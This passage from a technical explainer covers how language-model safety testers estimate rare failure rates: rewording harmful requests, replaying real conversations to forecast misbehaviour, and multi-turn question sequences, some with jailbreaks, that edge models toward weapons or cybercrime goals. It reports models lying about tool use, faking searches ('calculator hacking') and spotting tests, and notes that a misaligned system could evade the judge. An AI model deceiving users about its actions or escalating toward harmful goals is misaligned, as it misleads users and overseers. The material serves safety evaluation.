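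Jones and colleagues extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and they assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but that depends on the tail continuing smoothly. For Model E, the ten highest scores among 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly all correspond to a failure probability of one in a million, so they would provide no evidence of the prompts that fail half the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

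### Twenty-five ways to ask

Even a small change of wording can move a prompt far along this tail. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more persuasive. It refused to rewrite the other four. They estimated $\pi(c)$ for each version by importance sampling. The table gives their estimates for two of the requests.

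| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
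| | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

In the first row, the worst rewrite asked how to "belittle" someone, and the estimate rose 300 million-fold.

That factor may be misleading. The estimate for the original wording is far too low to check by counting how often the output appears in samples. The table also compares one wording with the worst of 25, so it would show an increase even if the original wording were typical. Some rewrites also changed the request slightly, such as one that dropped the second part of a two-part question about mistreating a dog.

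Direct sampling still supports the general finding. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 new replies to the original wording and 100 to its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the replies were new, lucky overestimates in the original search can't explain the increase.

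A benchmark with one wording per request therefore leaves out a large source of variation. If a tester draws $R$ requests, $w$ wordings of each and $k$ replies to each wording, the variance of the estimated mean has three parts:

$$\frac{V_{\text{request}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{wording}}}{Rw} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}{Rwk}$$

$V_{\text{request}}$ is the variance between the requests' average failure probabilities, and $V_{\text{wording}}$ is the average variance between wordings of the same request. Extra wordings reduce the last two parts, but only new requests reduce all three.

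### Predicting the worst unseen rewrite

Angell and colleagues used the same 7,725 rewrites to test a forecast. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the remaining 70% as prompts that the model would meet after release. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$. If $n$ future prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, then

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{i \le n} \pi(c_i) > \tau\Big] = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

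They estimated $F$ from the evaluation set and report that the formula reliably predicted the worst case in the unseen set at several thresholds. They discuss extreme value theory but fit no curve to the tail, so their forecast gives a probability of zero for any $\tau$ above the highest estimate in the evaluation set.

The unseen set also probably contained no new requests. With 25 rewrites per request and a random split, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests have wordings in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that some wordings of these requests help predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests. Testing prediction for new requests would require putting all the rewrites of each request in the same set.

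The formula's independence assumption holds if future prompts are independent draws from a large population. It fails if they arrive in groups, as when a user repeatedly rephrases a refused request. Suppose every wording exceeds $\tau$ for 1% of requests, and no wording does for the rest. For 250 independent prompts, the formula correctly gives a 92% chance of at least one above $\tau$. If the 250 prompts are instead 10 requests worded 25 ways each, the true chance is only 10%.

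The formula errs on the side of caution here, and does so more generally. Let $F_q(\tau)$ be the share of request $q$'s wordings that stay at or below $\tau$. With $r$ wordings of each of $n/r$ requests, the chance that none exceeds $\tau$ is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_q[F_q(\tau)^r]\big)^{n/r} \ge \big(\mathbb{E}_q[F_q(\tau)]\big)^n = F(\tau)^n$$

by Jensen's inequality. Grouping therefore makes the worst case less likely than the formula predicts, provided that $F$ is correct.

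But grouping also makes $F$ harder to estimate. The evaluation set contained about 2,300 rewrites of only 309 requests. If the rewrites were independent, the 1% share of weak spots would have a relative error of about 21%. With 309 requests, about three would be weak spots, and the relative error would be 57%. The random split hides this error because both sides contain the same requests. If the sample included six weak spots instead of three, the share would be around 2% on both sides, and the forecast would look accurate.

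### Replaying real conversations

All these prompts came from language models or benchmarks. To forecast failures among ordinary users, a tester needs prompts like theirs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes them from conversations with a model already in use. OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation through that message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply. Each prompt gets one reply, which is the best design for estimating a mean.

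Simulated users can be a poor substitute for real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, found that users used 50 or fewer words in 22.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 89.0% of real ones. Real conversations are also less likely to alert the model that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

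The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

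A high correlation is not very surprising when some categories are a hundred times as common as others. A tougher test is to compare the simulation with a naive forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it beat the naive forecast in 8. The table gives some of the best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

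| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for it was 21 times too low.

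To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test system and the live one, such as how the tools worked. The change in prompts between models would alone have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. So the old model's conversations seem to be a good enough source of prompts for a similar new model, but people might use a model with very different abilities for different things.

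Outside researchers cannot access these logs, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which still seems good enough for a rough estimate.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They corrected two errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes. They therefore don't treat the simulation's narrow statistical win over another baseline, which used deliberately difficult prompts, as confirmatory.

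### Where replay loses resolution

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their search of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to find it. They assumed the search catches anything that appears at least ten times, and they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each new kind. A random count with a mean of 20 falls below ten about 0.5% of the time, so the misbehaviour would have to occur in an average of 20 of the 700,000 conversations, or about 3 in 100,000.

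Forecasts for known categories can be somewhat lower, but they depend on very few cases. If the extremism forecast of 1.3 in 100,000 used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with the previous model, it was based on only two or three cases. To avoid forecasts of zero, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count, so even 200,000 conversations with no failures would have given a forecast of 2.5 in a million.

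Much rarer failures would usually go unseen. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. This would require a way to recognise those conversations, and the method couldn't find a failure that occurs only in a kind of conversation missing from the old logs.

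### From turns to whole conversations

Replaying conversations gives failure rates per reply, while users may care about the chance that something goes wrong at any point in a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, gives simple bounds. Let $E_t$ be the event that the reply at turn $t$ is unsafe, and suppose that each turn has at least a probability $p_{\min}$ of failing if no earlier turn has failed. Over $T$ turns,

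$$1-(1-p_{\min})^T \;\le\; \Pr\big[\text{at least one failure}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[E_t]$$

If every turn has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 regardless of what came before, both bounds are about 0.5% for a conversation of 50 turns. If failures come in clusters, the true probability can be well below the upper bound. For example, if the average rate per turn is the same but every conversation that goes wrong contains ten failures, only 1 conversation in 2,000 goes wrong, rather than 1 in 200.

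Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimate the probability for whole conversations directly. For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they generate 100 related but less harmful questions and link those with similar meanings in a graph. They then draw sequences of questions from the graph in several ways. One method picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another follows the links, sometimes towards a question close to the harmful goal. An adaptive version moves closer to the goal after an answer and usually backs away after a refusal.

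For each goal and each way of drawing questions, they run 50 conversations, have GPT-4o judge whether any reply achieves the goal, and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with random questions and jailbreaks, the median interval was 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons, it was 0.1% to 10.6%, which corresponds to one failure in 50. The lowest upper bound in their results, 7.1%, corresponds to no failures. With 50 conversations, the method can therefore identify models that fail often, but it can't certify that failures are rare. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a failure for each goal.

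In these guarantees, Wang and colleagues define the probability over sequences of questions and treat each reply as a function of the conversation so far. They conclude that an interval of 40% to 60% means that at least 40% of the possible sequences can produce a catastrophe. This follows if the model is deterministic and all sequences are equally likely. If the model samples its replies, the interval is still valid for the failure rate over questions and replies together, but every sequence might fail 40% of the time. In the adaptive version, the sampled replies also affect which questions come next.

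*BEAVER* separates the chance involved in drawing prompts from the chance involved in sampling replies. It draws 300 prompts per task, computes bounds on $\pi(c)$ for each without sampling replies, and uses them to classify the prompt as risky or not at a chosen threshold. The statistical guarantee then covers only the share of risky prompts. Even if none of the 300 prompts is classified as risky, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 1%, however precise the bounds for each prompt are.

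## What can make a small estimate wrong

All the estimators rely on the judge's verdicts, and most also rely on computed token probabilities. Small errors in either hardly matter when a model fails 10% of the time, but they can be far larger than a failure probability of one in a million.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a model's true failure probability on a prompt is one in a million. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies. Write $s$ for the share of failures that it catches and $f$ for its false-positive rate. The share of replies it flags is

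$$\pi_{\text{flagged}} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

About 101 replies in a million are flagged, of which only 0.9 are real failures. About 99% of the flagged replies are harmless, and the estimate is 100 times too high. Drawing more samples only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

A tester who knew $s$ and $f$ could solve the equation for $\pi$, but the correction is nearly useless when the output is this rare. A 1% error in $f$ changes the answer by about one in a million, which is as large as $\pi$ itself. Measuring $f$ to within 1% takes about 10,000 false positives, which would require 100 million replies known to be harmless. Those replies would also have to come from the same prompt, because a judge may be almost perfect on refusals and much worse on replies that describe a crime in order to warn against it.

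Reading the flagged replies works better. Among 10 million direct samples, the judge flags about 1,009, and a person who reads them all can pick out the 9 real failures. But if they mistake 1 in 100 false alarms for real failures, they will also count about 10 harmless replies, which roughly doubles the estimate.

Missed failures can make the estimate far too low. In this example, the judge catches 90% of failures, which makes the estimate only 10% too low. But a judge that catches 90% of failures on a benchmark may catch none of one particular kind, and the model may mostly produce that kind. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation of their method and add that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

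### Proposals that learn the judge's mistakes

Many of the faster methods use the judge to decide where to sample. Angell and colleagues use the judge's verdicts to choose their steering settings, and twist functions are trained on replies that the judge has flagged. The ideal proposal for such a search is the target model's distribution conditioned on a flag, so a better search produces more of the replies that the judge flags by mistake. In the example, 99% of the replies from the ideal proposal would be harmless.

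A steered copy can also err in the opposite direction. If the judge's false positives are all oddly worded refusals, a copy that rarely refuses will rarely write them. The weighted estimate might then be close to one in a million while direct sampling gives 101 in a million. A tester would probably blame the steered copy, even though its estimate is nearer the truth.

When samples are weighted, human readers should focus on the replies with the largest weights. In the earlier example of 500-token replies, about 13 of 1,000 failing replies had half the total weight, so reading those 13 checks half of the estimate. To check the whole estimate, the tester can draw flagged replies at random with probability proportional to their weights, then multiply the estimate by the share that the reader confirms. If the reader confirms 30 out of 100, the estimate falls to 30% of its original value.

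The steered copy also makes missed failures easier to find. Suppose it fails half the time and the judge still catches 90% of failures. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge passes about 550, of which 50 are failures, so someone who reads 100 of the passed replies will find about nine failures. Under the target model, only 1 passed reply in 10 million is a failure. The reader should weight these failures like any other sample. An audit can't correct the estimate for failures that the copy never writes, because they don't appear in the sample.

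### One sampler, one probability

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate of $\pi(c)$ holds for only one set of decoding settings. Suppose a failure requires three unlikely choices in a row, and at each one the failing token has probability 0.02 and the safe token has 0.98. At temperature 1, the probability of failure is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million. The table shows how this probability changes under other settings if the sampler applies the temperature before it truncates.

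| Temperature | Top-p threshold | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 0.06 in a million |
| 1 | none | 8 in a million |
| 1.3 | none | 109 in a million |
| 1.5 | none | 336 in a million |
| 1 | 0.99 | 8 in a million |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 336 in a million |

Without truncation, the probability rises about 1,900-fold between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. With top-p at 0.95, it is exactly zero until the temperature reaches about 1.32. The safe token's probability then drops below 0.95, and the rare output's probability jumps to about 125 in a million. A tester who correctly found a probability of zero at temperature 1.3 would have no warning of the jump. Raising $k$ in top-k sampling can cause the same kind of jump, since a token ranked 41st becomes possible only when $k$ reaches 41.

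A tester who has the logits can reuse stored replies for new sampling settings by recalculating their weights. This works only if the old settings allowed every reply that the new ones allow, so it is safer to collect samples without truncation. Reweighting for a different temperature also makes the weights more unequal as replies get longer.

Software can cause a related mistake by sampling from one distribution and reporting the probabilities of another. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists top-p sampling and processed log-probabilities as sources of such errors, and its remedy is to report probabilities from the distribution the sampler used. Suppose the proposal uses top-p and keeps 98% of the probability at each token, but the software reports the probabilities from before truncation. Each reported probability is then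 2% too low, and over 500 tokens the importance weight $p/q$ comes out about 24,000 times too high.

### Small differences over 500 tokens

Two programs can also assign different probabilities to the same token when their settings are identical. Developers often generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute probabilities for training with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both programs load the same parameters, but their probabilities differ because they use different low-level routines, orders of addition and numerical precision. The order of addition matters because a computer rounds after each operation, so $(a+b)+c$ may not equal $a+(b+c)$.

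To see what this does to importance sampling, let $q_s$ be the distribution that the program really samples from and $q_c$ the one that the scoring program calculates. The weighted estimate then converges to

$$\sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x,c)\,\frac{q_s(x \mid c)}{q_c(x \mid c)}$$

instead of $\pi(c)$. If the log-probabilities differ by a steady 0.01 per token, the last factor is $e^{5}$ for a 500-token reply, and the weight is off by a factor of about 150. If the differences have the same typical size but vary independently around zero, they mostly cancel. The error in the log of the weight is then about $0.01\sqrt{500} = 0.22$, or a factor of 1.25. So the average size of the gap isn't enough to tell how wrong a long weight will be.

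One reason to expect some steady drift is that the sampling program chooses a token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. Sampled tokens therefore tend to score slightly higher in that program than in the other. The average difference is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is roughly half the variance of the gap. For a typical gap of 0.01, the drift adds up to only about 2.5% over 500 tokens. A drift of 0.01 per token would require a typical gap of around 0.14.

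Some measured gaps are much larger. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two kinds of program on the same Qwen3-8B weights, using a sentence from a reply to a mathematics problem. The average absolute gap in log-probability was small, but for some tokens it was close to 1.0. One such token changes a weight by a factor of about 2.7.

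Rare failures may be especially sensitive to the disagreement between the two programs. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) treats this disagreement as a small error, of size at most $\epsilon_{\max}$, added to each logit. An error $\delta$ in a token's own logit changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\delta$, so it hardly affects a token with probability 0.99 but has nearly its full effect on one with probability 0.001. Under the same model, no token's log-probability can change by more than $2\epsilon_{\max}$, so for replies of up to $T$ tokens the two programs' failure probabilities differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\epsilon_{\max}T}$. For 500 tokens, this bound is 2.7 if $\epsilon_{\max}$ is 0.001, but about 22,000 if it is 0.01.

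The disagreement can be eliminated in at least some systems. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) replaced the relevant routines in both vLLM and FSDP, and the two then gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities for Qwen3-8B. Routines designed only to make results independent of batch size (the number of requests processed together) had left a noticeable difference.

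A tester who can't replace the routines can measure the numerical error by running the importance sampler with the steering switched off. The proposal is then identical to the target model, so every weight should be exactly 1, and any difference is numerical error. This test covers only tokens the target model usually writes, so the error on failing replies could still be larger.

### The same program on a different day

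The same program can also give different results when the hardware or batch size changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the results for greedy decoding with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and the length of replies varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' replies diverged on essentially every problem, within about the first 100 tokens. The original study found that 32-bit arithmetic largely solved the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei.

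According to the same summary, He and Thinking Machines Lab identified a cause in 2025. The order in which a program adds numbers depends on the batch size, so a public service's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. The lab's replacement routines remove this variation on a given type of processor, but they slow matrix multiplication by about 20%.

This probably matters little for replies sampled at temperature 1, because $\pi(c)$ becomes an average over slightly different versions of the same model. The effect is greater for greedy decoding, where a prompt should fail either always or never. If a prompt's two leading tokens are nearly tied, it might fail when the server is busy and pass when it is quiet.

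### Checks beyond the reach of counting

A tester who has dealt with all these errors still needs evidence that the estimate is right, and direct sampling can't provide it for very rare failures. Yang and colleagues point out that estimating a probability of one in a billion with 10% relative error takes about 100 billion sampled replies.

Researchers usually test the method on more common failures instead, and assume that it keeps working as failures get rarer. This assumption failed for Dorman and colleagues' Markov chains. They estimated Yang and colleagues' moderately common events accurately, so they would have passed any test that stopped at $10^{-4}$, but they missed all the events rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

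A more direct check uses events whose probability the tester can work out another way. Yang and colleagues ask how often a chosen token $v$ appears anywhere in a reply $x$ of $L$ tokens. Instead of waiting for the token, they draw ordinary replies from the target model and add up its probability at each position:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid c, x_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin x_{<\ell}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ drops every position after the token's first appearance. The sum equals, on average, the probability that the token appears, because each term averages to the probability that the token first appears at that position. If the token has a probability of $10^{-10}$ at each of ten positions, a reply that doesn't contain the token still gives an estimate of $10^{-9}$. The same set of replies can be used to estimate the probability of every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest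 events in two of the main test settings, the reference values had relative errors of only 0.74% and 1.32%.

Success on such events doesn't guarantee success on harder ones. For single tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token replies, Yang and colleagues' method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. When the event was three given tokens in any order, the largest reduction was only 196-fold, or 11-fold including the computation used to train the proposal. These events were also less rare, which accounts for part of the difference. A failure such as harmful advice can take far more forms than three tokens in any order, and no formula gives its true probability.

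Repeating the whole estimate shows how much it varies by chance, but the runs can agree closely and all be wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu ran their activation-splitting method five times on each of 264 target tokens. Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by at most a factor of about 1.3. The errors varied much more from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Chance variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error. They traced some of the worst underestimates to the incorrect tail of the distribution that the method fits to the model's activations and uses in every run.

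A small estimate is more credible when different estimators agree on it, especially if they tend to err in opposite directions. QLD, which recombines parts of different activations, tends to overestimate the rarest tokens, while activation splitting sometimes underestimates them badly. If both gave about one in 10 million, that would be more convincing than five matching runs of either. But two estimators that use the same judge or scoring program will also share its errors.

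### Which estimator wins depends on the penalty

Comparing estimators also requires a rule for how bad each error is. Squared relative error is a poor choice for rare events, though a natural one. Yang and colleagues note that it assigns a penalty of 81 to an estimate ten times the true probability, but at most 1 to any underestimate. A method that always returned zero would therefore score better than one whose estimates were always ten times too high.

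Parulekar and Liu study this problem in Wu and Hilton's setting, where the input is random and the model always picks its most probable token. They object that Wu and Hilton's Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and that Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a curve, which required knowing the true probabilities.

Their replacement, for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, is

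$$q^{\alpha-2}\int_{q}^{\hat q} (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ determines how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 3. At $\alpha = 2$, the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, and the underestimate's loss is nearly five times the overestimate's. The table gives average losses on Wu and Hilton's eight input distributions, without the fitted curve.

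| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Activation splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Wu and Hilton had found that the two importance samplers, MHIS and ITGIS, were the most accurate on average. Here they come last in every column, because they often fail to find any input that produces the target token and so return zero. (Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.)

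The ranking of the other two methods depends on $\alpha$. Activation splitting does better when the penalties are symmetric, although the 2-layer result is nearly a tie. QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the largest penalties. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone auditing catastrophic risks might prefer QLD, while someone worried about false alarms might prefer splitting. QLD is also at least 300 times faster.

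The average losses at $\alpha = 2$ depend heavily on a few severe underestimates. On the 2-layer model, random hexadecimal strings account for about 90% of the average loss for both QLD and activation splitting. With the value of $\varepsilon$ used here, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 30 million if it is $10^{-5}$. These losses therefore depend on $\varepsilon$ as well as on the quality of the estimates, although Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude.

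Errors in the reference probabilities also contribute to the loss on the rarest tokens. The relative error is about 48% at a probability of $10^{-9}$, which is still small compared with the estimators' own errors.
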